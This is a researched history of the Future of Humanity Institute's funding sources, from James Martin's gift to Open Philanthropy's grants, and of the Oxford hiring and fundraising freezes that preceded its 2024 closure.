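# How the Future of Humanity Institute was funded, and why its growth brought conflict with Oxford

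## What FHI was and who paid for it before 2015

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a University of Oxford research institute that studied humanity's long-term prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. It brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. Their best-known subject was existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, but they also wrote about the ethics of human enhancement, the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and how to reason well with little evidence. In its closing statement, FHI complained of "increasing administrative headwinds" within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Those troubles became most serious after FHI had won its largest grants. For most of its first decade it had very little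 money, and much of that money came with conditions.

FHI was part of both Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy (the Faculty) and the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary school that opened in 2005 as the James Martin 21st Century School. The Faculty housed the institute, employed its staff and administered its grants, while the School supplied most of the early money. Many of the details come from one insider, Anders Sandberg, who arrived as a researcher in January 2006 and stayed to the end. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute's final report, gives funding amounts, but Sandberg warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

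Restricted funding is money that a donor ties to a stated project, while an institute may spend unrestricted funding on any of its work. Reserves are unrestricted money that an institute holds back to cover gaps between grants. Overhead is the share of a grant that goes to the host university's general costs. Open Philanthropy (2017), the grantmaker that later became FHI's main funder, put the institute's unrestricted reserves at about £327,000, or roughly four months' costs at its spending of around £1 million a year. That figure dates from after the leanest years.

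### James Martin's gift

James Martin was a British IT entrepreneur and futurist who had studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s. In June 2005 he gave the university what was then the largest donation in its history. The journalist Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, puts it at more than £70 million, while Guinnessy (2005), in *Oxford tackles the future*, reported £60 million, or $100 million. The gap probably comes from exchange rates. In 2009 the environmental news site edie gave the figure as $100 million (£71 million), converted at that year's weaker pound.

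The gift endowed a whole school, of which FHI was one small part. The endowment yielded £3 million a year, according to *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, a notice from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. The School had a small hub, with a director and some fellows, and a group of research institutes. All but one of those institutes got three years of funding based on a project outline with defined objectives. FHI's initial three-year term, which its members liked to recall once the institute had lasted nineteen years, was therefore the School's usual term and not a judgment on Bostrom's subject.

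How Bostrom got one of these grants is less clear. He was already a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty. According to the account Ough pieced together two decades later, Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin meant to fund research about the future, and Bostrom made his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors. FHI staff used to tell a more dramatic story, in which Oxford seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner and Bostrom won him over by talking about existential risk. Martin is dead, and Bostrom cannot confirm the story. He no longer remembers which dinner happened when, and he told Ough that there was no single turning point. The dinner may well have taken place, but the School was awarding three-year grants on the basis of written outlines, so a pitch to the development office is enough to explain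 FHI's grant.

There is better evidence for Martin's later interest in the institute, because Sandberg saw it himself. Martin argued for FHI on his visits to Oxford and attended its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. He thought of the twenty-first century as a "make or break century". This view suited FHI, whose job within the School was to look out for long-term, overarching dangers while its sister institutes dealt with more specific topics.

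Despite his interest, FHI's funding was modest. Sandberg reports that the School's core funding for FHI totalled £1.3 million from 2006 to 2012, including the original grant and its extensions. That is roughly £200,000 a year, or about a fifteenth of the School's endowment income.

### Adding up the sums

In 2011 FHI won a second round of funding from the School, through a programme on the future of technology that Bostrom also directed. Sandberg lists this and the institute's other early income in a footnote. The last column shows shares calculated from his amounts, which total about £4.4 million.

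| Source of money | Years | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, core grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | 30% |
| Oxford Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | 27% |
| A private donor, as a supplement to that programme | with the programme | £225,000 | 5% |
| Amlin, an insurer | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | 21% |
| Other private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 | 17% |

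Sandberg sums this up as 60% from the School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors, which roughly matches the amounts. The split is 57% to 21% to 22% if the £225,000 counts as private money, and 62% to 21% to 17% if it counts with the programme it topped up.

A bigger problem is that Sandberg describes the split as covering 2005 to 2016 but leaves out several grants that he mentions elsewhere in the same report: EU money for a project on human enhancement, a €2 million award from the European Research Council, and $1.8 million that FHI researchers received in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit. Counting either of the last two in full would push the School's share below half. The 60/20/20 split therefore describes FHI's funding well only until about 2014.

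Oxford's own dates for the School's support also disagree. The Oxford Martin School's project page, *The Future of Humanity Institute*, says that direct funding ended in 2012, but the School's later announcement, *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), says that it ran until 2015. Sandberg's list mostly reconciles the two, because the core grant stopped in 2012 and the technology programme continued through 2014. That programme was formally separate, but it is reasonable to count it as FHI's, since Bostrom directed both from the same premises. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (2014) also describes FHI's manager as head of administration for three "constituent programmes": the core research, the technology programme and the Amlin project. In practice, the three programmes' separate funding supported one group of people.

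### What scarce money did to the work

Each of FHI's three sources of funding came with its own obligations. In its first years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and it shared an office building, Littlegate House, with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, a friendly group of Oxford philosophers. FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, ran from 2006 to 2008 on EU money. According to CORDIS, the project aimed to study the ethics of using biotechnology to improve healthy people's cognition, mood, sporting performance and lifespan, through literature searches, workshops and a conference. The coordinator was in Bristol, and FHI and the Uehiro Centre handled cognition. Sandberg says the staff produced the "deliverables" that the funder required and tried to keep a protected space for the questions they really cared about.

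FHI still produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007. It held a workshop in 2007 on whole brain emulation, which means copying a mind onto a computer. In 2008 it held the catastrophic risk conference and published a book of essays on the same subject. These topics were close to Bostrom's main interests. The shortage of money seems to have reduced FHI's focus more than its output, and Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of the early writing may have been done to satisfy grants rather than to advance the mission.

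In another footnote he quotes a complaint that an FHI member had posted on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who cared about risks from AI. The member wrote that without enough unrestricted money from philanthropists, "we have to chase academic funding pots", and that those grants forced the institute to do less relevant work. Private donors, the member added, might then see this work as a reason not to give.

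This complaint seems inconsistent with the table of sums, which lists no academic grants. Perhaps the writer counted the School's programmes as academic funding, or perhaps the grants were small. But even small grants can take a lot of time, and there is independent evidence that they did. A LessWrong post from November 2012, *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, reported news from two members of staff that the full-time research team had grown to seven, its largest yet. Two of the seven, Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, were being paid from the institute's "non-assigned" money until somebody could find grants for them. This was a normal use of reserves, but it shows how little slack there was in the budget. An FHI researcher who answered questions under the post said that more money would go on hiring, on longer contracts, and on freeing people from writing applications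 or "slavishly following" the terms of their existing grants. He guessed that this would lead to more work on AI risk.

The Amlin money is the clearest case of FHI's research following its funding. In May 2013 the Oxford Martin School announced a three-year project that would pay for three full-time researchers and a project leader under Bostrom's direction (*FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk*, 2013). Insurers relied on the same few mathematical models of catastrophes. If those models shared a mistake, every firm would make it at once, and Amlin wanted to know whether this could cause a collapse like the financial crisis of 2007–08. The project produced a white paper and a scorecard that firms and regulators could use to measure the risk.

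That question is reasonably close to FHI's interest in how experts misjudge rare disasters, but Sandberg still calls the project "not a natural fit". Amlin paid about £300,000 a year, more than the School's core grant had ever averaged, and four posts was a lot for a team that had numbered seven the previous autumn. The money probably also did some good beyond insurance. The project manager's job, as advertised in *Vacancy at the Future of Humanity Institute*, included looking for new sources of funding and offered a chance to contribute across the rest of FHI.

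Restricted money gave FHI nearly as much freedom as unrestricted money when the restriction was broad and the funder was sympathetic. The School's technology programme covered long-range technological change and its effects on society, a remit wide enough to pay for work nobody had planned. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne used its funding to produce their famous estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. The programme also brought in Vincent Müller, a philosopher to whom Sandberg gives much of the credit for FHI's conferences on AI.

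As long as money was short, FHI also had strong reasons to keep its work intelligible to the philosophers around it, which matters for the later quarrel. Its members felt that they had to write papers other academics would recognise as academic. The panels that approved their appointments included outside members of the Faculty, who had to be able to understand what a candidate would produce. The School wanted research with an answer to "so what?" and was happy to support policy outreach.

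### Was FHI one man's project?

FHI depended heavily on James Martin's endowment in its early years, though this did not mean it was bound to fail after he died in June 2013. The School he endowed supplied more than half of the early money on Sandberg's list. Sandberg, who does not tend to flatter donors elsewhere in his report, writes that Martin's role "cannot be overstated". In 2005 no ordinary academic funder was likely to back a subject with no track record and no home discipline, so without Martin there would probably have been no institute, or at least not then and not in Oxford.

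Martin's money reached FHI through an endowed school he had founded, which kept paying after he died. The core grant had ended the year before his death, but its successor, the technology programme, was in place from 2011 and continued for more than a year after he died. The Amlin contract was public a few weeks before his death. Amlin and private donors provided about £1.9 million, or 43%, of the £4.4 million on Sandberg's list. FHI continued for nearly eleven years after Martin's death and did its most expensive work in that time.

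Around 2013, FHI had few alternatives to funding from the insurer Amlin. In a December 2013 discussion of where to give, *Donating to MIRI vs FHI vs CEA vs CFAR*, one LessWrong reader chose FHI over a rival AI-risk charity because FHI seemed to need an insurance company "to stay afloat". That was an outsider's impression, but it fits what FHI's staff had been saying about their grants. If Amlin had said no, the institute might have shrunk back to a handful of researchers. That risk ended soon after, when the success of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought in richer donors.

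The School had funded FHI because it wanted that kind of research. The Faculty's role was to employ the staff and process the grants. When the School's last programme ended, FHI still had a host in Oxford but no major funder there, and nearly all of its money would come from outside the university.

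## The grants from Musk, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which was a year old and had no paid staff, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and FHI took part. FLI also published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI safe and beneficial, and leading researchers from Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind signed it. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, this agreement led Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, to commit $10 million. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Musk also advised, announced the gift on 15 January (CSER 2015).

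Musk gave the money to FLI, and FHI had to compete for a share of it.

### From $10 million to 37 projects

FLI planned to spend $6 million on a first round of grants and to keep the other $4 million for whatever looked most promising later. According to Open Philanthropy, which worked closely with FLI on the round, Musk required FLI to pay out the $6 million at $2 million a year for three years. This was awkward because applicants could propose projects of one, two or three years. If a quarter of the first year's $2 million went to one-year projects, FLI would have $500,000 in each of the next two years with no project to spend it on.

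Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded the grants. It gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Its staff read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave promising ones without funding. Around May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. In late June they attended the meeting where a review panel made the final choices, and they settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had rated among the strongest. They also persuaded many applicants with shorter projects to spread their budgets over more years so that Musk's money could cover them.

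The funding therefore totaled $7,186,000, of which Musk supplied 83% and Open Philanthropy 17%. On 1 July FLI announced that it planned to award about $7 million to 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. FLI's later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives a total of $6.5 million, perhaps because some of the recommended grants were reduced or never made.

FLI also capped overhead at 15%, so nearly all of the money would go to the research itself, and universities would get little towards the cost of running the projects. Some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate overhead with their universities, and Open Philanthropy listed this confusion among the things FLI could have handled better.

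### Bostrom's centre, and what Musk gave FHI

The largest award in the round, $1.5 million, went to a research centre on AI policy that Bostrom had proposed. It was the only centre FLI funded, and it received about a fifth of the money. FLI had advised other finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 stood a better chance.

Bostrom argued that the centre was needed because policy tends to lag behind dangerous technologies, as it had with nuclear fission. He thought safety strategies for AI might take decades to put in place, so somebody should work them out before machines overtook human abilities. FHI and CSER were to run the centre together. According to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), the centre's leaders were Bostrom and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed FHI before becoming CSER's first executive director.

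Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists the centre's early output, which included a paper by Bostrom on openness in AI development, a draft by the philosopher Toby Ord on lessons from the atomic bomb, and a paper on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. The centre's main legacy was the Governance of AI Program, which Bostrom directed with the political scientist Allan Dafoe and which later became FHI's largest team.

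Newspapers have often reported that Musk gave FHI £1 million. That figure is a rounded conversion of the $1.5 million grant, then worth about £960,000, for a centre shared with Cambridge. FLI awarded the grant after an academic review, and Open Philanthropy had paid for part of the round. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) made all of this public from the start, but Musk is the only donor named in the headline. If each grant drew on the two donors in proportion to their contributions, Musk's part of the centre's grant was about $1.25 million, or £800,000, before Cambridge took its share.

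However, the newspaper figure leaves out two smaller grants to FHI researchers from the same round, which the Oxford Martin School mentioned in *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). Owain Evans won $227,212 to develop algorithms that learn what people value from their choices, even irrational ones (Kumar, *AI Researcher Owain Evans*). Owen Cotton-Barratt won $119,670 to model which kinds of AI safety work should be funded first (Kumar, *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*). With the centre's grant, the total is $1,846,882, which must be the $1.8 million that Sandberg says FHI researchers received.

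That total is an upper limit, because it includes Cambridge's part of the centre and because Cotton-Barratt also worked for another Oxford organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The two universities' announcements do not give the split between them.

In July 2018 FLI awarded another $2 million from Musk's gift, including $225,000 to FHI researcher Evans at Oxford and $276,000 to his FHI colleague Dafoe for the Governance of AI Program (Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*). FLI listed Dafoe under Yale, so Oxford may never have handled his grant.

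A reasonable guess is that £1 million of Musk's money supported FHI's work, but Musk did not choose the institute himself. This matters because his name later became a liability.

### A European grant

In August 2015 the European Research Council awarded Bostrom €2 million, as the Oxford Martin School announced in *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). The project looked for a better principle than the precautionary principle, which says that society should hold back from a risky technology until scientists understand its dangers. Bostrom objected that studying the dangers can also be dangerous. A geoengineering experiment, for instance, might cause the catastrophe that the researchers were trying to assess. His team planned to test its own principles on geoengineering, on biotechnology that could also be used as a weapon, and on machine intelligence.

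FHI had now won about £2.6 million in one summer, counting the joint centre's funding in full, which was slightly more than the £2.5 million the Oxford Martin School had given it between 2006 and 2014. But all of the new money was for specified projects and would end with them.

### Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant

In early 2017 most of FHI's income came from academic grants, which Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) describes as "lumpy and hard to predict". Open Philanthropy had already given the institute £88,922 to hire Piers Millett, a specialist in biosecurity (protection against dangerous pathogens). In March 2017 it added £1,620,452 in unrestricted support.

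FHI planned to put most of this, £1 million, into its reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on junior staff. Its existing reserves covered only four months' costs, which had made it hard to employ people. FHI could offer only a conditional job to a researcher whose salary depended on a pending grant application, and it could not promise to keep staff if their grant ran out before the next one began. The larger reserves would cover more than a year's costs, enough for FHI to make firm job offers and promise to keep staff between grants.

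Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, based the case for it largely on Bostrom. Beckstead thought *Superintelligence* was FHI's most significant output and the best strategic analysis of the risks from advanced AI, and he hoped the grant would help Bostrom produce more such work. He was also impressed by the other researchers' breadth and their sympathy with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good with limited resources. FHI was also collaborating with DeepMind on technical safety work, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a similar focus and record.

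It published its doubts as well:

- Junior researchers worked without much attention from a senior scientist, and might have chosen better projects or done them better with more guidance.
- A large part of FHI's most influential work came from Bostrom, whose own research already had funding.
- The institute had little experience of policy analysis and advocacy.
- Its technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology was somewhat limited, which could damage its credibility or cause it to miss important points.

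Together, the first two doubts weaken the case for expanding FHI. Extra money could pay for more junior researchers, but it could not increase the time Bostrom had for research. Because he gave junior researchers relatively little guidance, doubling the budget might produce much less than double the results. Open Philanthropy believed that Bostrom had deliberately chosen to spend his time this way, and did not think the choice was necessarily unreasonable.

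Open Philanthropy asked whether FHI could make good use of more people, but none of the published doubts was about Oxford. It apparently assumed that the Faculty could hire them.

### The 2018 award

Sixteen months later, Open Philanthropy made a far larger commitment. Its *Future of Humanity Institute* page for July 2018 describes a series of awards worth up to £13,428,434 over three years. The money was for work on AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy (FHI's name for the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-term future). The largest parts were for a training programme under Cotton-Barratt and recruiting and keeping staff in biosecurity and AI governance.

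This may have partly answered the doubts of 2017, because Cotton-Barratt and Dafoe could supervise young researchers themselves, which would make growth depend less on Bostrom's attention. This is a guess, since the page for the 2018 award is brief and does not cover risks.

The University of Oxford and the Oxford Martin School both announced the award as "up to £13.3 million". Open Philanthropy's total of £13,428,434 rounds to £13.4 million, so rounding doesn't explain the difference. Oxford's figure is probably the original maximum, since the School published the news in October 2018 and Open Philanthropy updated the amount five times between November 2018 and January 2021.

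The two figures differ by about £128,000, which matters less than how much of the money was certain. Open Philanthropy committed £6 million to Oxford up front, and the rest depended on hiring. By the last update, in January 2021, it had committed $12,250,810. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about £9.4 million, or 70% of the maximum. FHI had evidently hired enough people to secure more than £3 million beyond the initial sum, while roughly £4 million remained conditional. Not all of the committed money was spent, and Sandberg reports that a large part of the grant went unused.

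The award was still very large by FHI's standards. Spread over three years, the maximum was about £4.5 million a year, while FHI had recently been spending £1 million a year. The up-front money alone would have doubled that budget for three years, and FHI had other grants too. The early income on Sandberg's list totalled £4.4 million over a decade, slightly less than one year of the new award at its maximum. The award was also the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. FHI had seven full-time researchers in late 2012 and grew to around 40 staff, including non-researchers, just before the pandemic.

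Sandberg calls Open Philanthropy's funding "generous and unrestricted", which is true of the 2017 grant. The 2018 award was for particular programmes, and much of it was for new posts. It may well have felt unrestricted, because Open Philanthropy shared FHI's aims and the award covered most of what FHI wanted to do. FHI could not recruit for the new posts on its own, because the Faculty employed its staff. The faster growth that Open Philanthropy wanted therefore meant more appointments for the Faculty to process.

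### The later grants and the total

Open Philanthropy kept funding FHI after 2018. In February 2020 it awarded $939,263 for new DPhil (Oxford's PhD) positions. That May it awarded $1,586,224 to hire more people for the Research Scholars Programme, the training scheme that Cotton-Barratt led. In 2021 it gave another $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's programmes for early-career researchers. A committee set the amounts of all these grants by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy said it saw the pros and cons much as before.

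The table shows the eight grants that Open Philanthropy lists under FHI's name. Open Philanthropy awarded some of them in pounds and converted those sums to dollars at the time.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Hiring Piers Millett for biosecurity | $115,652 |
| March 2017 | General support | $1,995,425 |
| July 2018 | AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy | $12,250,810 |
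| February 2020 | DPhil positions | $939,263 |
| May 2020 | Research Scholars Programme | $1,586,224 |
| 2021 | Early-career research programmes | $3,121,861 |
| Probably 2021 | A survey of economists | $30,000 |
| November 2021 | Administration and operations | $400,000 |
| **Total** | | **$20,439,235** |

The best available total is therefore $20.4 million, 60% of it from the 2018 award. This is the amount Open Philanthropy awarded or committed, and FHI spent less. The total excludes the part of the 2018 award that stayed conditional and Open Philanthropy's contribution to the FLI round. *Future of Humanity Institute*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, also gives a total of over $20 million by July 2022, but it probably relies on the same list. The other funder it names, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had given nearly $250,000. By then FHI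 relied on Open Philanthropy much more heavily than it ever had on James Martin's school.

Open Philanthropy paid the $400,000 for administration through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity outside the university, whereas the $3.1 million for early-career researchers had gone through Oxford. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* dates the $400,000 grant to November 2021. Open Philanthropy gave the same charity a further £1.5 million for the Oxford offices that FHI shared with several other organisations, a grant that Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation* dates to December 2022. Counting that grant in full would raise the total to about $22.3 million, but FHI was only one of the tenants.

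Open Philanthropy did not publish its reasons for giving money through the charity rather than the university. According to FHI, the Faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, so the charity may have been the easier way to get money to FHI. A university's overhead also normally helps pay for administration and office space, which FHI's main funder was now buying separately.

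## The case that Oxford's rules kept FHI from using its money

Bostrom, Sandberg and other former staff broadly agree that FHI had the money to grow after 2018 but left much of it unspent because it lacked permission to hire and lacked the administrators to get each hire and grant through Oxford's procedures. Sandberg blames the Faculty's limited capacity for hiring and the freezes it later imposed. Bostrom is more critical, and told the journalist Tom Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when Oxford was adding rules and procedures "to throw sand into the gears".

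In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an article for the magazine *Asterisk*, Ough reports that every former member of staff he spoke to thought Oxford had designed the freeze and related measures to hold back their work. They were all on one side of the dispute, and *Asterisk* receives money from Open Philanthropy. Their belief about Oxford's motives is hard to test, but their account of the obstacles is easier to check because some of Oxford's rules are public and Open Philanthropy published how much it had committed to FHI.

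### Whom FHI could hire, and for how much

Every new post had to go through the Faculty, whose appointment panels included people from outside the institute. The University of Oxford's *Joint appointment procedures*, which cover academic posts shared with a college, say that outsiders add expertise and "a broader view". FHI's research posts were different, but the same reasoning presumably applied. This arrangement suited FHI badly once it wanted specialists in machine learning and pandemics. However, Sandberg dates the pressure to satisfy outsiders to the early years, so it may have mattered less after 2018.

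He is more emphatic about senior researchers whose home discipline belonged to another faculty, whom he calls "nearly impossible" to hire. At least one was hired. Dafoe, a political scientist, was an associate professor at Oxford when he founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018, according to the centre. But the 2018 award was largely for AI and biosecurity, and most senior people in those fields work outside philosophy.

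Sandberg also writes that FHI could not hire people without a conventional academic background, such as a postdoctoral post at an elite university. He thinks this harmed minorities and sometimes practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. Oxford's general guidance was more flexible. Its *Planning a recruitment* lets a selection committee ask candidates to pick out their best work, so that people with "atypical careers" can show its quality. So the obstacle was probably how the Faculty and its panels judged candidates, not a university-wide ban.

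Pay followed the university's scales, however much a donor was willing to give. A University of Oxford (2020) circular told departments to refer to its new salary scales when making appointments. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, his book's chapter on FHI, Ough (2025) recounts an example from Bostrom. A man with a doctorate in law from Yale came to FHI as an unpaid intern, did menial office chores, and later became a low-level administrator. Bostrom said that job paid "next to nothing" because of the salary rules. An institute can find a few people willing to work on these terms, but FHI could not use its new wealth to attract more of them.

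Bostrom thought the underlying problem was cultural. He told Ough that the Faculty would appoint somebody to teach ancient philosophy and look for a successor forty years later, whereas FHI kept changing what it studied and wanted to hire quickly. A former member of his team said that FHI once lost a new recruit because the Faculty was slow. That is only one case, but FHI needed to recruit far more often than a department with permanent staff.

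FHI's short contracts were partly its own choice. Sandberg explains that firing people was "basically impossible" within the university, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years. This let it take a chance on unusual candidates and part with those who did not work out. By his rough estimate, FHI offered an extension to 30% of the people it hired. He thought the policy also favoured people who loved the work over careerists.

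The policy created a lot of work for the Faculty. If 40 people had contracts averaging two and a half years, 16 contracts would end each year. If 30% of those people stayed on, FHI would need about 11 new appointments a year to stay the same size. The true number was probably lower, since several senior researchers stayed until the end, but any long hiring freeze was bound to shrink FHI quickly.

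### How slow hiring held back income

More than half of Open Philanthropy's 2018 award depended on hiring, so a vacancy held back income as well as work. For example, a post funded at £60,000 a year would bring in £180,000 over the award's three years. If FHI took a year to fill the post, it could use at most £120,000 of that before the award ended, unless the funder extended it.

In little over a year, FHI secured nearly all the conditional money it would ever get from Open Philanthropy. It secured almost none in the next sixteen months. Open Philanthropy had committed $12,066,810 by September 2019, according to the version of its grant page published by Good Ventures, the philanthropic organisation that ran Open Philanthropy until 2017. The final total that Open Philanthropy reported in January 2021 was only $184,000 higher. Open Philanthropy had raised the maximum by £100,000, or roughly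 $130,000, which may explain most of the increase.

Most of those months came before the freeze on FHI began in late 2020, which fits Sandberg's claim that the Faculty was already short of administrative capacity. But there are other possible reasons. In early 2020 Open Philanthropy began paying for new scholars and doctoral students through separate grants, so those recruits may not have counted towards the older award. FHI was also running out of room. Sandberg's floor plan of Littlegate House from October 2019 shows the office at its most crowded, and he recalls staff cramming desks into "every conceivable space".

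Sandberg does not say how much money went unspent. He refers to the whole £13.3 million, so he may be counting both the committed money that FHI failed to use and the roughly £4 million that Open Philanthropy never committed. Either way, FHI had funding for people it did not hire.

### The 308 emails and the forecasting grant

FHI also needed administrators to handle grants. Its best-known complaint concerns a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. FHI could not spend the money until it reached the institute's account within the Faculty, which took reading and writing 308 emails. One of FHI's administrators turned this into a joke unit of work, "the Oxford".

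At five minutes an email, one Oxford would be about 26 hours of work. Sandberg does not say when this happened, how large the grant was or what the emails were about. The grant may also have been unusually troublesome, since people tend to choose extreme cases for jokes. But much of the paperwork for a grant is probably the same whatever its size, so small grants may hardly have been worth having.

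The failed forecasting grant was more serious. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, FHI researchers set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project, which gave several governments tailored policy analysis and reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led the work, wanted to add medium-range global forecasts, which could have warned of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money. According to Ough, the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because the grant would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

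Kulveit told Ough that universities process grants too slowly for a crisis, and he came to worry that they would also be too slow for other risks FHI studied. Ough reports that FHI staff thought such delays led to deaths. That is possible, but only if the forecasts would have been right and governments would have acted on them. It is easier to accept that FHI had a funder, a team and an urgent project but could not take the money.

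Oxford had also just tightened its rules on contractors. The University of Oxford's *Recruitment freeze and Redeployment Protocol* (2020) required a recruitment panel to consider any contractor appointment from 21 April 2020. The university's *Recruitment Protocol Glossary* (2020) lists IT contractors with their own companies among the workers who also needed checks under IR35, the British tax rules for contractors. Ough does not mention these rules, but they would have slowed a project that depended on hiring outside engineers quickly.

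### Two freezes in one year

Those contractor rules were part of a recruitment freeze across the university, which then employed about 15,000 people. The BBC's *Coronavirus* (2020) reported that Oxford was freezing recruitment because the pandemic had made its finances uncertain, and that its vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson, had announced the freeze in an email to staff. It was to last an initial 12 months. How the freeze affected a post depended mainly on who funded that post.

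| Type of post | Approval needed from April 2020 |
|---|---|
| Research, grades 1–10, paid for entirely by external grants | The department's own |
| Administrative, paid for externally | The division's, plus a central panel's for new posts, contract extensions and external advertisements |
| Senior research or administrative | A central panel's, whoever paid |
| Contractor | A recruitment panel's |

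Most of FHI's junior researchers should have been exempt if Open Philanthropy's money counted as an external grant. The rules do not define "external grant", and Oxford had called the 2018 award a donation. However, in May, a month after the freeze began, Open Philanthropy (2020) made its grant for hiring research scholars, so it apparently did not expect the rules to prevent those appointments.

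The rules were less clear about administrators. The main text exempts any post in grades 1 to 10 funded entirely by external grants, but the summary at the end lists externally funded administrative posts among those needing approval. A later version for Oxford's science departments, the University of Oxford's *Recruitment Protocol in MPLS*, exempted both kinds of post if external money covered at least 80% of the cost, but FHI belonged to a different division. If the Faculty followed the stricter reading in 2020, FHI would have had trouble hiring the staff it needed to process everything else.

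Ough writes that in late 2020, to the shock of FHI's staff, Oxford stopped the institute from hiring any new staff or research scholars and from raising funds. This looks like a separate decision from the university-wide freeze earlier that year, which applied to recruitment and exempted research posts that brought their own money. Ough attributes the freeze on FHI to the university, whereas Sandberg and the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement attribute it to the Faculty. None of them quotes a written order or sets out its terms.

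Ough reports that the hiring freeze was briefly relaxed "every now and then on a negotiated basis", but does not say whom FHI managed to hire.

The fundraising freeze evidently had at least one exception too, so it was less complete than the closing statement implies. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $3.1 million for early-career researchers, and the money went through the university. Perhaps FHI negotiated an exception, or had agreed the grant before the freeze. The money may also have been meant to keep existing programmes going, which the Faculty could have found easier to accept than expansion. But money for research scholars was of limited use if FHI needed special permission to recruit them.

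### From forty staff to closure

An FHI veteran told Ough that in 2019, before the freeze, staff listed threats to the institute's survival in a shared document. Many of them suggested some form of administrative obstruction, including a hiring freeze. FHI was then close to its peak of around 40 staff.

FHI's largest team, the governance group GovAI, left in 2021. Sandberg writes that it became independent to escape the Faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. GovAI gave a different reason at the time. It said that DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior role and that the university would not let him hold both jobs. Without a dual appointment, GovAI could not remain an Oxford centre, so it became a non-profit. It had already considered leaving, partly because it expected much lower administrative overhead outside Oxford and most of its members worked elsewhere.

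The two accounts are compatible, but GovAI's is more specific about what prompted the move. The university set the rule that GovAI describes, and there was a reasonable case for it. One reader of the announcement objected that a DeepMind employee would have a serious conflict of interest in leading research on how to regulate AI companies. But GovAI had a reason to be tactful, since several FHI staff still needed the university's approval to work with it. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates the separation to June 2021.

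By June 2022, FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. GovAI's departure explains part of the fall, and short contracts and the freeze probably explain most of the rest. Sandberg says that FHI lost lead researchers and, above all, junior ones because of the freeze. Open Philanthropy had awarded the institute millions of pounds since 2017, so a shortage of money does not explain the fall well. The decline despite this funding is the strongest evidence for the former staff's case, although it does not show why Oxford withheld permission.

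FHI was losing administrators as well. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations roles and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left that June. The Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of Singh's hours. In the same year, FHI found it could no longer update its website.

Senior staff considered joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university, but they were reluctant to give up the Oxford connection. They also discussed a transfer to the Faculty of Physics. When that failed, they suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotage, though Ough offers no evidence of it. Oxford then suspended Bostrom for part of 2023 while it investigated an offensive email he had written in 1996.

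In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI had adopted short contracts so that it could let people go easily, which meant the Faculty could now end the institute without dismissing anyone. Bostrom told Ough that he had expected the Faculty to "let us bleed out". In March 2024 a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April.

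## The case that FHI mishandled its host, and where the accounts differ

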